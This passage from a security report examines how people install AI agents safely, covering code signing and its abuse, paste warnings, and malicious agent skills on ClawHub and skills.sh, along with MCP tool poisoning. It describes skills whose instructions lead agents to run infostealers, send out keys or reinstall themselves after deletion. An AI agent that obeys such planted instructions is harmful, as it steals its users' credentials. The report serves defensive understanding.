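| Inside the build system | No protection | No protection if the build signs the result | No protection |
| Runs a look-alike site | No protection | No protection if the site supplies the instructions | No protection if the site supplies the instructions |

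HTTPS normally stops an attacker on the network from altering a download. If it fails, perhaps because the attacker has obtained a false certificate for the domain, the attacker can change both the program and its checksum. A signature still works because the attacker doesn't have the publisher's secret key.

The publisher's signature is most useful against somebody who changes files after publication, as the attacker did in Cursor's cache.

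npm signs the packages it distributes, but that signature shows only that a file came from npm. If a thief steals a maintainer's publishing credentials and uploads a malicious version, npm signs that version too. A separate signature from the maintainer would help if the secret key were on another device, but the thief may get both the key and the npm login if they are on the same laptop.

Signing helps least against look-alike sites, which seem to be the attack that people installing AI agents meet most often. The fake Claude Code pages had no reason to include a verification step. If one did, the attackers could publish their own key and fingerprint, and a careful visitor who followed every step would see "Good signature". The checks built into Windows and macOS work better here because the attacker doesn't write the instructions for them, but a pasted command can avoid some of these checks,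 and criminals can get valid certificates.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal business that charged each customer thousands of dollars to sign their malware. The group, which Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, used Artifact Signing, Microsoft's signing service for developers. Applicants have to pass an identity check, so Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities.

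Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours. That limits how long a thief can sign new files, but a signature with a trusted timestamp can remain valid after the certificate expires. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand certificates it attributed to the group, and in May 2026 it disrupted the service, which had been running for about a year.

One customer had the group sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams, then bought ads that reached people searching for the real program. Victims who ran the installer gave the attackers remote access, and some later had their files locked by ransomware. This attack was much like the campaigns against Claude Code users, except that the downloaded file had a valid signature.

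Attackers have also obtained certificates by breaking into a certificate authority. In April 2026, an attacker used a support chat to send DigiCert's staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), the attacker took over two support computers and found codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. The attacker could use those codes to collect extended validation certificates, which require a stricter check of a company's identity.

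DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker, who had used some to sign an infostealer called Zhong Stealer. Outsiders reported 11 of those 27 to DigiCert after finding them on malware. The second computer had no working security monitoring, and DigiCert did not notice the intrusion there for almost two weeks. The company said it had been "lucky" that a researcher got in touch.

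SANS, a security training organisation, adds that DigiCert backdated each revocation to the day it had issued the certificate. Windows may continue to accept a signature made before the revocation date, so backdating removes this exception for everything the attacker had signed.

Criminals can also apply for certificates in the normal way. Meeting notes from the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and software makers agree rules, describe shell companies that exist only to sign malware. Some criminals wait until a shell company is old enough to avoid extra checks, for example three years old, and then request many certificates. Others impersonate dormant companies in places where official company records are easy to change.

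Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) gives an example from November. The victim received a renamed copy of the genuine Microsoft Word that looked like an advertising contract. When opened, Word loaded a malicious component from the same folder. The component was signed with a new extended validation certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. It is unclear how the attackers got the certificate. The file the victim opened carried Microsoft's own signature, so a user who checked only that file would not have seen the practice's name, which might have made them suspicious.

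On Macs, an attacker can get an app through Apple's scan by leaving the malware out of the app. In *From ClickFix to code signed*, Xhaflaire (2025) examined a fake installer for a messaging app in December 2025. The installer had a valid signature and Apple had notarized it. When opened, it downloaded a script, removed the script's quarantine label and ran MacSync, the infostealer that attackers later spread through shared chats on claude.ai. Unlike earlier versions, this one didn't need the victim to use the terminal.

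Apple revoked the certificate after Xhaflaire's employer, the security company Jamf, reported it. AppleInsider's *Malware bypassed macOS Gatekeeper by abusing Apple's notarization process* also describes a 2020 case in which Apple's scan missed malware inside the app itself. In the newer case, the only malicious code in the app may have been the code that fetched the script.

Some Mac developers are critical of notarization. One comment in *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025) argues that Apple introduced it to make people afraid of installing apps from outside its App Store. That seems too harsh, since Apple could at least cut off this app's developer account once it knew about the malware. But that didn't help people who had already opened the app.

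An attacker can even misuse a genuine program with a valid signature. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* describes a fake website that offered a desktop app for the financial company River. The download was really ScreenConnect, a legitimate program for controlling computers remotely, signed by its maker, ConnectWise. ScreenConnect stored its control server's address in a part of the file that the signature didn't cover, so the attackers could insert their own address without breaking the signature. An AI agent has a similar weakness if its signature covers the program but not its settings.

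### When OpenAI had to replace its certificates

The Axios compromise also reached the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. On 31 March 2026, an automated build process downloaded and ran the malicious Axios 1.14.1. That process had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for the ChatGPT desktop app, the Codex app, Codex's command-line version and the Atlas browser. Anyone who stole those credentials could have made malware look like OpenAI's own software.

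OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't get the company's signing certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available to the build process. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name but decided to replace the certificate. It traced the exposure to a build process that used a movable version label instead of an exact version for one tool and had no waiting period for new packages.

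OpenAI announced the certificate's replacement on 10 April but scheduled the old one's revocation for 8 May. Revoking it immediately could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine copies signed with it. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would have blocked a newly signed fake by default. The delay was reasonable given that protection and the lack of any known misuse, but it depended on users not overriding the macOS warning.

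Three days after the planned revocation, the TanStack attack put the replacement certificates at risk. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' computers and stole a limited number of credentials from source code repositories the employees could access. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products. OpenAI again found no sign of misuse and replaced the certificates, planning to revoke the old ones on 12 June.

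OpenAI had begun introducing waiting periods and provenance checks after the Axios incident, but those two computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download.

Mac users therefore had to update their OpenAI apps by a deadline twice in about five weeks, or the apps might stop working. An urgent update notice about a certificate problem is also an obvious lure for criminals to copy. OpenAI told users to update only from inside the app or from its official pages, and to avoid links in emails, messages and ads. Updating inside the app is better for beginners because they don't have to find the right page.

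Some companies restrict which Mac apps their staff can run. OpenAI told them that its Team ID, the code Apple uses to identify a developer, would stay the same, but the certificate's fingerprint would change. Rules based on the fingerprint blocked the new apps until someone updated them. A rule based on the Team ID kept working, but on its own it couldn't distinguish the new certificate from the old one, which OpenAI feared had been stolen.

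## Can non-expert users check what they install?

A signature protects people only if a person or program checks it. Since 1999, researchers have studied whether ordinary users can do such checks, mostly with encrypted email and conventional software. Nobody seems to have published an observational study of non-experts installing an AI agent, so applying these results to agents requires some inference.

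### Checking by hand

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. PGP works on the same principles as gpg, the tool in Anthropic's manual check. The 12 participants were experienced email users, but beforehand none could explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message to five members of an imaginary campaign team.

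In *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, Wheeler (1999) told other developers that only four of the 12 people had completed the task and that three had emailed the secret unencrypted. Seven found the right function but encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so the recipients couldn't read it. They had misunderstood what the keys were for, and a beginner with the same misunderstanding has little reason to compare a key's fingerprint with the published one.

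Newer software didn't solve the problem. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) asked pairs of people to exchange messages with Mailvelope, which adds PGP to ordinary webmail. Nine of the ten pairs failed, and only one of those nine got as far as exchanging public keys, according to BuzzFeed News. Checking a download is easier because the user doesn't need to create keys, so the failure rate would probably be lower.

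*Towards Usable Checksums* (Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,000 American internet users about software downloads. About 71% of those with a computer downloaded programs from places where somebody could have tampered with the files, but only 1.7% checked them. When asked what they would do with a checksum on a download page, 5.2% chose the correct answer, while 18.2% said it would make them doubt the website and look for something else. Publishing a checksum might therefore put off more beginners than it protects.

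The team then tested 40 students in Lausanne under favourable conditions. The students downloaded four programs, typed a command the researchers supplied, and compared the result with the checksum on the web page while a device tracked their eyes. For the third program, the researchers had changed the middle 44 of the checksum's 64 characters. Fifteen students (38%) didn't notice. In the other tasks, those 15 spent about four seconds looking at the checksums, while the students who caught the change spent almost 16 seconds. The 12 students who already knew about checksums did no better than the rest.

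This was an unusually difficult test. An attacker would need about 16<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>24</sup>, attempts to make a malicious file whose checksum has the same first ten and last ten characters as the genuine one, which is beyond most criminals. An ordinary malicious file's checksum would almost certainly differ near the start, where the students looked most. But the students knew they had to compare the checksums, and people at home may be less careful. Cherubini and colleagues summarise an earlier online experiment in which 1,047 participants missed more than 10% of similar near-matches.

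Manual checking would protect very few people even at the students' success rate. If 1.7% of users check their downloads and 62% of those notice a mismatch, about one user in 100 catches the bad file. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different groups, but most people who miss the bad file would be those who never check.

### What people do with warnings

Cherubini and colleagues also built a Chrome extension that compares checksums automatically and warns the user if they differ. The same 40 students then downloaded a program with a wrong checksum. The extension detected the mismatch every time, but only 16 students stopped when they saw the warning. Eight of them deleted the file, so it stayed on the computer in the other 32 cases.

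Most of the students who carried on said they ignore pop-ups on web pages because there are so many and some are scams. That habit is sensible on most websites, and several students said they would have taken the warning more seriously if the browser had shown it in a separate window. After spending more than half an hour verifying files and answering questions about it, 26 of the 40 students still couldn't explain what the check was for.

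In a later trial, 134 people used the extension for four months, and it significantly reduced human errors. However, only 0.01% of the sampled websites that linked to programs published a checksum, so the extension usually had no checksum to compare with the download.

The design of a warning strongly affects whether users heed it. Cherubini and colleagues cite two studies from 2013. In the first, users of one browser ignored warnings about insecure connections twice as often as users of another. In the second, drawing attention to the most important part of a warning halved the rate at which people installed potentially malicious apps.

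The evidence about AI agents is more limited. Zheng and colleagues cite Shome and others (2026), who reviewed 102 commercial agents and ran a usability test with 31 people. Participants often misunderstood what the agents could do, and the agents were poor at monitoring their own work. The test measured usability, not security, but someone who misunderstands what an agent can do will probably struggle to judge its permission requests.

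Sometimes the screen doesn't show enough for anyone to judge what they're installing. *Cuckoo Attack* (2025) tested nine combinations of agent and code editor, and most didn't display the command that starts an MCP server.

Pattnaik and others' analysis of public posts by non-experts also found mostly negative feelings about security problems. People ask for help only after they notice a problem, and victims of InstallFix may notice nothing wrong, so such posts probably miss many of the failures that matter most here.

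### Gatekeeper and SmartScreen

Apple and Microsoft often let users override their automatic checks of downloaded programs. Gatekeeper on macOS warns users about apps that Apple hasn't notarized, and scammers responded by talking people through the steps for dismissing those warnings (Snell, 2026, *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature*). Apple then made those steps harder. 9to5Mac notes that an earlier macOS update removed a right-click shortcut for opening blocked apps, so users now have to approve them in System Settings.

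Snell reports that most scammers gave up that trick, so the extra effort seems to have worked. Many switched to commands for the Terminal app, which usually avoid Gatekeeper's check.

On Windows, the equivalent warning comes from SmartScreen. When someone downloads a file, the browser normally attaches a label called the Mark of the Web, which records where the file came from. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), a blog post by a Microsoft employee, traces this label to 2003. When the user opens a labelled program, SmartScreen looks up the reputation of the file and its publisher. It warns about programs Microsoft knows to be malicious and programs too few people have used for Microsoft to judge. An honest developer's new program can therefore cause the same warning as new malware.

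OpenClaw's one-line command for Windows usually avoids this check too, because PowerShell runs the script as text instead of opening a labelled file.

Honest developers sometimes have to teach users to dismiss these warnings. Vigils is a program for protecting passwords and keys, and its developers don't yet have the paid certificates that Apple and Windows expect. Their *Verifying your download* tells Mac users to remove the quarantine label with a terminal command, and Windows users to click "More info" and then "Run anyway".

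The developers explain why the warnings appear and ask people to verify the program's build record first. But that verification requires GitHub's command-line tool, while dismissing the Windows warning takes two clicks. A beginner may well skip the verification and just dismiss the warning, and a fake installer could come with the same instructions.

### Warnings about pasted commands

Apple added a warning for people who paste commands into Terminal in macOS 26.4, which it released on 24 March 2026. The alert's title is "Possible malware, Paste blocked", as MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) records, but the user can click "Paste Anyway". According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, the alert appears only if all these conditions hold:

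- The user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common programming tools installed.
- The text comes from a browser, a messaging app or a similar program.
- More than 24 hours have passed since the user first set up the Mac.

The conditions keep the warning from appearing for people who paste commands all day. text/plain roughly estimates that 99.99% of pastes are harmless, so a warning on every paste would almost always be a false alarm. The share of malicious commands is probably much higher among people who rarely open Terminal and have just copied something from a web page.

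Apple's conditions also explain some early confusion about the warning. AppleInsider couldn't reproduce it and wondered whether it was a hoax. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026) includes a report from a user who pasted a curl command piped into bash and saw no alert. People who test such features tend to have programming tools and use Terminal often, so the conditions would exclude them.

Sources disagree about whether the warning depends on the text. Snell, who had spoken to members of Apple's security team, wrote that macOS looks for specific strings on the clipboard. But Apple says the warning appears whatever the text contains, and acodega's *macOS Tahoe 26.4* found that even "hello world" triggers it. Snell may have been describing a separate malware check that Apple added in the same update.

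Because the alert ignores the text, it can't help a user tell a genuine command from a fake one. Suppose a fraction *p* of the commands that novices copy from web pages are malicious. Under Apple's conditions, the alert appears for every malicious command and every genuine one, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(malicious | alert) = *p* × 1 ÷ (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1) = *p*

The alert a Mac shows when it blocks a pasted Terminal command doesn't indicate whether that command is malicious. Someone installing Claude Code with Anthropic's real command sees the same message as someone using a copied page, and has to click "Paste Anyway" to continue. The alert can still help by making people pause and telling them that scammers use pasted commands. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* advises people not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from.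 Few beginners could meet that standard, even for a genuine installer.

Installing an agent can also turn the protection off. acodega found that clicking "Paste Anyway" once disables the alert permanently. The alert also won't appear for anyone who uses Claude Code in Terminal every week, because they never reach the 30-day limit. OpenClaw's installer may add Homebrew, which normally installs Apple's programming tools, and having those tools stops the alert too. A non-expert who installs one agent safely may therefore get no warning when a fake page offers a second one.

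### Blocking known malware

The malware check in macOS 26.4 has fewer gaps of this kind. It works in any terminal program, not just Apple's. Apple says that macOS follows the programs a pasted command starts, checks the internet addresses they use against a list of known malicious ones, and looks for behaviour typical of malware. If it finds a match, it stops the command and shows an alert. Cult of Mac notes that the alert has no button for continuing.

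*ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) describes one case in which macOS blocked a malicious command from a fake HBO Max advertisement. The protection can therefore work outside Apple's tests, but one case doesn't show how often it does. A list of known addresses is also weakest against new ones, and the attackers who imitated Claude changed theirs constantly.

Windows Terminal shows a simpler warning when pasted text contains a line break. This can give people a chance to stop before several commands run, but text/plain points out that it relies on them suspecting an attack. OpenClaw's Windows command fits on one line, and a malicious command can too, so both can be pasted without triggering the warning. Many attackers have avoided terminals by telling people to paste into the Windows Run box, a small window for starting programs.

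In September 2026, ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026) described a campaign called TerminalFix that directed people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell instead of the Run box, partly because attackers can run longer scripts there. The Windows Terminal warning should catch multi-line scripts, but it is unknown how many people it stopped. Microsoft advises organisations to disable the Run box for people who don't need it and to teach staff to recognise these attacks, but home users usually have nobody to do either for them.

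A browser can also block a malicious command before the user pastes it into a terminal. In July 2026, Opera introduced Paste Protect, which is on by default (Opera, 2026). According to CyberInsider, it looks for patterns typical of malicious scripts on Windows, Mac and Linux, and when it finds one, it blocks the copying and marks the tab in red. This should work best against commands with scrambled text. It is less clear how Opera treats a short command that downloads and runs a script, since genuine installers for AI agents have the same form as many fake ones.

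Neither Apple nor Opera seems to have published figures on how many infections these features prevent. Attackers kept trying to get Mac users to paste malicious commands after March 2026, including through the shared Claude chats that Trend Micro tracked from May to June. These campaigns don't show whether the warnings reduced the number of victims, since many Macs may not have had the update.

### Should the computer refuse?

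Cherubini and colleagues concluded from their experiment that the browser should block a file when its checksum is wrong and make the user take a deliberate step to unblock it. They argue that people who ignore a warning haven't necessarily accepted the risk, because they may not have noticed the warning. Antivirus programs already work this way when they quarantine a suspicious file.

| Design | What the user has to do | Evidence | Main weakness |
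|---|---|---|---|
| User verifies by hand | Know about the check, run it and compare the results | 1.7% check downloads; 62% of students noticed a near-match | Almost nobody starts |
| System warns | Notice the warning, believe it and stop | 40% of students stopped; 20% deleted the file | People ignore or dismiss it |
| System refuses | Nothing, unless they want to override it | No comparable trial with users | It can block genuine software |

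The figures in the first two rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers had told the students to compare checksums by hand, whereas the warning interrupted them during another task. The advantage of automatic refusal is mostly inferred from the failures of the other designs, but the inference is strong because automatic refusal removes the steps at which most people failed.

Refusing to install a program is most justified when a specific check fails. A signature that doesn't match the file may have an innocent cause, such as a damaged download, but the user loses little by downloading the file again. Agent makers can build in automatic checks that reject such files without help from Apple or Microsoft. For example, Vigils' automatic updater accepts only updates signed with the project's key, and users don't have to do anything. Homebrew and apt also compare checksums automatically.

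Blocking a program just because its developer is unknown is harder to justify. Such a rule would stop some malware, but it would also force people like the developers of Vigils to pay for certificates and pass identity checks before anyone could easily try their work. Criminals have obtained valid certificates, so honest hobbyists could find the rule harder to satisfy than an organised gang.

Automatic refusal also gives the operating system's owner more power. Objective-See, which makes free security tools for Macs, had built its own protection against malicious pastes. Apple based its version on system notifications that outside developers couldn't use, so Objective-See had to rely on a less dependable method. Owners also make mistakes. Microsoft Defender, for example, removed genuine DigiCert certificates. Apple lets people report a website that it has wrongly listed as deceptive, but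 they may have to wait for a correction before they can install the software.

Snell accepts that Macs will be less secure than iPhones because Mac users can install software from any source. In 2018, a member of Apple's security team promised that the company would never prevent Mac users from running whatever code they wanted. Letting users override a block keeps to that promise, but if they have to do it too often for legitimate software, they will learn to click through the warning. Blocking software rarely and making the override slow would avoid much of this problem.

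Apple already does something like that for AppleScript, a language for automating Mac programs. If macOS blocks a malicious script that is running only in memory, the user has to save it as a file before asking to override the block. This takes an expert a minute and gives a beginner more time to question the instructions on a web page. A scammer could still talk someone through the steps, as happened with Gatekeeper, but each extra step gives the victim another chance to stop.

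Refusing unsafe installs and signing software both protect users least against look-alike sites, especially when the malware is new and the site's address isn't on any blocklist yet. Beginners are safer from these sites if they can get the agent from an app store or package manager where the publisher is already registered, because they don't have to judge a web page.

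## How safe are skills and other add-ons?

Beginners can encounter malicious skills even in an official marketplace. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, shows descriptions, download counts and scan results, much like an app store. In early 2026 almost anyone could publish there, and within weeks hundreds of its skills were leading users to malware.

### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, which contains a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tools. A tool performs one action, such as a web search, while a skill sets out when to act, which steps to take and when to stop. The paper cites a benchmark in which carefully prepared skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points,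 so people have a good reason to install them.

According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares a skill's description with the current task and, if the skill looks useful, loads its full instructions into the text the model works from. Most agents include the descriptions of all installed skills in every request, so a skill the user has forgotten about can still influence the model.

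OpenClaw treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). The paper describes a malicious skill that worked through the model's instructions and bypassed the part of OpenClaw that checks commands.

Studies disagree about how many skills also put code on the computer. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44.1% of 16,755 ClawHub skills, compared with 12–16% on other sites. Koc and colleagues found code files in only about 10% of 67,453 ClawHub skills at the end of May. Growth alone can't easily explain the gap, since the smaller collection had more skills with scripts than the larger one had with code files. The two teams probably counted different files. A skill without code isn't necessarily safer, because its instructions can get the agent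 to download some.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In late January 2026, attackers signed up as ClawHub developers. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) add in *ASTELD* that the project didn't require code review for new skills.

Around 1 February, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The attackers offered things people were likely to search for, including cryptocurrency tools and YouTube downloaders, and 29 of the skills had names resembling ClawHub's own.

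The documentation looked professional, but under "Prerequisites" the attackers claimed that the skill needed another program. They sent Windows users to a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't open, and Mac users to a page with a command to paste into Terminal. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, the infostealer that other attackers spread through fake OpenClaw repositories. Attackers used the same trick on the fake installation pages, but here users encountered it inside the marketplace, after they had installed the real OpenClaw.

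Three of the other six skills didn't need the user to install anything else. One, disguised as a weather tool, read an OpenClaw settings file that can hold keys and sent its contents to the attacker. Two others searched a betting site as advertised, but a line hidden in the working code gave the attacker control of the computer.

Later reports gave higher totals, which are easy to mistake for a single rising count.

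| Malicious skills | Date in 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 | About 1 February | Every skill then on ClawHub, checked by Koi |
| 1,184 | By 5 February | All malicious skills known to have appeared on ClawHub, counted by the security company Antiy |
| 824 of more than 10,700 | 16 February | Koi's total after further scanning |

Koi's total more than doubled in about two weeks, but the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8% because ClawHub grew even faster. Li and colleagues attribute the 1,184 figure to a widening investigation. However, VPNCentral dates that number to 5 February, 11 days before Koi reported 824, so at least part of the difference must come from how each company counted.

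Antiy's *ClawHavoc* counted 1,184 skills, many of which ClawHub had already removed. It reports that 3,498 skills were left after the removals. Dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would give a misleading share, because the second number excludes the removed skills. According to VPNCentral, 12 accounts published all 1,184, and one of them published 677.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, used a stricter count and got a much smaller number. They examined 3,984 skills from several marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. They also found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills, but an honest developer can introduce such a problem by mistake.

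It is unclear how many people ClawHavoc infected. Snyk, the security company where Beurer-Kellner works, found a fake skill called "clawhub" with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, and the attacker returned the same day under a new name. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads for another publisher's malicious skills. Some of those users presumably skipped the extra installation step.

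### Clean copies that turned malicious

A check at publication can't catch a skill that becomes malicious later. In July 2026, an attacker exploited this weakness on skills.sh, a directory run by the software company Vercel. The directory lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, and publishers keep those skills in their own GitHub repositories.

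Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the attack. On 2 July, the attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills, still harmless, had appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide, which the skills presented as the only supported way to install Paperclip. An agent that followed the guide ran an infostealer, which searched more than 100 places for login keys and passwords.

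The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The malicious command was in a separate document that the agent was meant to open only when someone wanted to install or start Paperclip, so a user who read only the main files would have seen nothing wrong.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole group. That doesn't mean 1.7 million victims, for several reasons:

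- The counter records installs, so one person or automated system can add to it many times.
- Zenity added up the counts for several related skills. Individual skills repeatedly showed nearly 300,000 installs each, which suggests that many users received the whole set at once.
- Some installs happened before 11 July, when the skills were still clean.
- The malware ran only if an agent followed the setup guide or the user ran the attacker's copy of Paperclip.

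Zenity doesn't know how many people were affected, but the skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list on the day they turned malicious. A beginner could easily have taken that ranking as a sign of safety.

The same attacker also published two infostealer packages on PyPI. Researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. A 24-hour waiting period would therefore have protected PyPI users but not people who installed the skills, apparently because few people were looking for malicious skills.

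Removing a listing also doesn't remove the copies on users' computers. Users have to delete those themselves, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. The article also notes that Zenity sells security software for agents.

Zenity (2026) reported dozens of dangerous skills in public registries that August. One had more than 250,000 installs and had gone unnoticed for months. Another contained instructions for the agent to reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it, so deleting a skill's folder might not be enough to remove it.

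An attacker may be able to take over a skill that people already use. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that outsiders could take over, which would have given them control of 121 listed skills. One of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installs.

### Why scanners miss malicious instructions

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines, and with ClawScan, its own language-model review. On 1 June, it announced a partnership with NVIDIA to add a third kind of analysis.

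Antivirus engines mainly look for known malware and suspicious code. A ClawHavoc skill could contain neither, because its harmful part was an English sentence that sent the user elsewhere. VirusTotal (2026) traced one skill to a script on a text-sharing site. The script downloaded the malware from another server. Sixteen engines recognised the malware, but it was never in the skill. To find it by scanning the skill, a scanner would have had to follow each step, and the attacker could have changed the script after the scan.

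Scanners that read the instructions have a different problem, which is that the same sentence can be helpful or harmful. An instruction to send a summary of someone's email to an outside address is fine if the address belongs to that person. Koc and colleagues found that warnings about data leaving the computer were slightly more common among skills ClawHub rated clean than among those it rated suspicious.

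Some harmful skills contain no malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. It got the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill.

This was one of five malicious skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub between February and May, after scanning had begun. Two of the others used almost the same "Prerequisites" trick as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one of them. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

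Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the company's malicious test skills got past the scanners used by ClawHub and skills.sh, as well as one made by Cisco. Attackers can also test their skills against these scanners before publishing them.

### What the scanner studies measured

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, the latest public versions on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. In the table, a flag means the scanner rated a skill suspicious or malicious. The last column covers the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious in its final review.

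| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of the 206 it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, for known malware | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Instructions and the access a skill asks for | 48.7% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 (1.3%) by all three. Those 468 are 0.69% of all the skills studied. Most of the flags were only warnings about risk, although Zheng and colleagues describe the 81.9% as skills flagged as malicious. SkillSpector produced about nine in ten of the single-scanner flags.

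The other two scanners hardly agreed with each other either. VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same result for 87.4% of skills, which sounds high, but they would have agreed on 86.7% by chance because both leave most skills unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.874 − 0.867) ÷ (1 − 0.867) ≈ 0.05

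A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scanners can still be useful when agreement is low, because they look for different things, but a pass from one is little help in predicting what another would find.

The 206 verdicts are also unreliable as a list of the malicious skills, because a language model made almost all of the final decisions and the published labels don't include human checks. Most of the researchers worked for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, which run parts of this system, although the results don't make it look good.

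*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillVetBench, a test that started with skills already confirmed as malicious. Some methods missed up to 89% of the malicious skills whose danger lay in written instructions or in several parts working together. That figure is the worst result, so it doesn't represent the failure rate of scanners in general.

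SkillVetBench first has a language model assess the whole skill. It then runs flagged skills in a sandbox and records which files, programs and websites the agent uses. This can reveal harm that isn't visible in the text, but the researchers ran a skill only if the model and a marketplace scanner had both flagged it, so the sandbox couldn't catch harmful skills that either one missed. They also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that may respond to malicious instructions differently from current models.

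### False alarms

Scanners also flag many harmless skills. According to figures from Koc and colleagues, ClawHub judged 156 of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag to be malicious, which works out to 0.44%. It judged 50 of the 31,853 skills without a flag to be malicious, or 0.16%. Flagged skills were therefore almost three times as likely to be judged malicious, but more than 99% of them weren't. A flag from VirusTotal is more informative, but ClawHub still judged only about 3% of the skills with one to be malicious.

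Many of the other flags accurately describe a risk. One clean skill needs access to a user's account to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, and Koc and colleagues consider both the warning and the clean verdict correct. A beginner would find it hard to know what to do with these two results. Trail of Bits found that even Anthropic's official skills for Office documents contain a script that would look highly suspicious if it came from a stranger.

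Holzbauer and colleagues tried to separate real threats from false alarms. They collected 238,180 skills at a time when the sites' own scanners were flagging 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on a third site. They then checked 2,887 flagged cases to see whether each skill matched the GitHub project around it and whether the project looked established. Only 15 (0.52%) still seemed suspicious.

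This is good evidence that scanners exaggerate the danger, but the method could miss some fake skills. The fake Paperclip skills came with a complete copy of the real project, so they would probably have matched the files around them, though the copy's short history might still have exposed them.

Malicious skills are a small share of the total by other measures too. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. The number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026, which is still about 0.3% of the total. But a user's risk depends on which skills become popular, and the fake Paperclip skills show that malicious ones can become popular.

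### MCP servers and editor extensions

An MCP server can mislead an agent in much the same way as a skill. When the agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a description in ordinary language. In an attack called tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a description. A calculator's description might include an instruction to read a password file before adding two numbers. The user may never see this text.

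A server's owner can also change a description after people have come to trust it. If the server runs on somebody else's computer, checking the signature on the user's own software won't reveal the change, because the agent receives the new description when it connects. A server on the user's own computer usually runs with the user's permissions, so a security flaw can give an attacker access to that computer even if the server isn't malicious.

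Scanner warnings are a poor measure of how common tool poisoning is. The scanner SkillSpector flagged 5,084 ClawHub skills, but ClawHub judged 1,621 of them clean.

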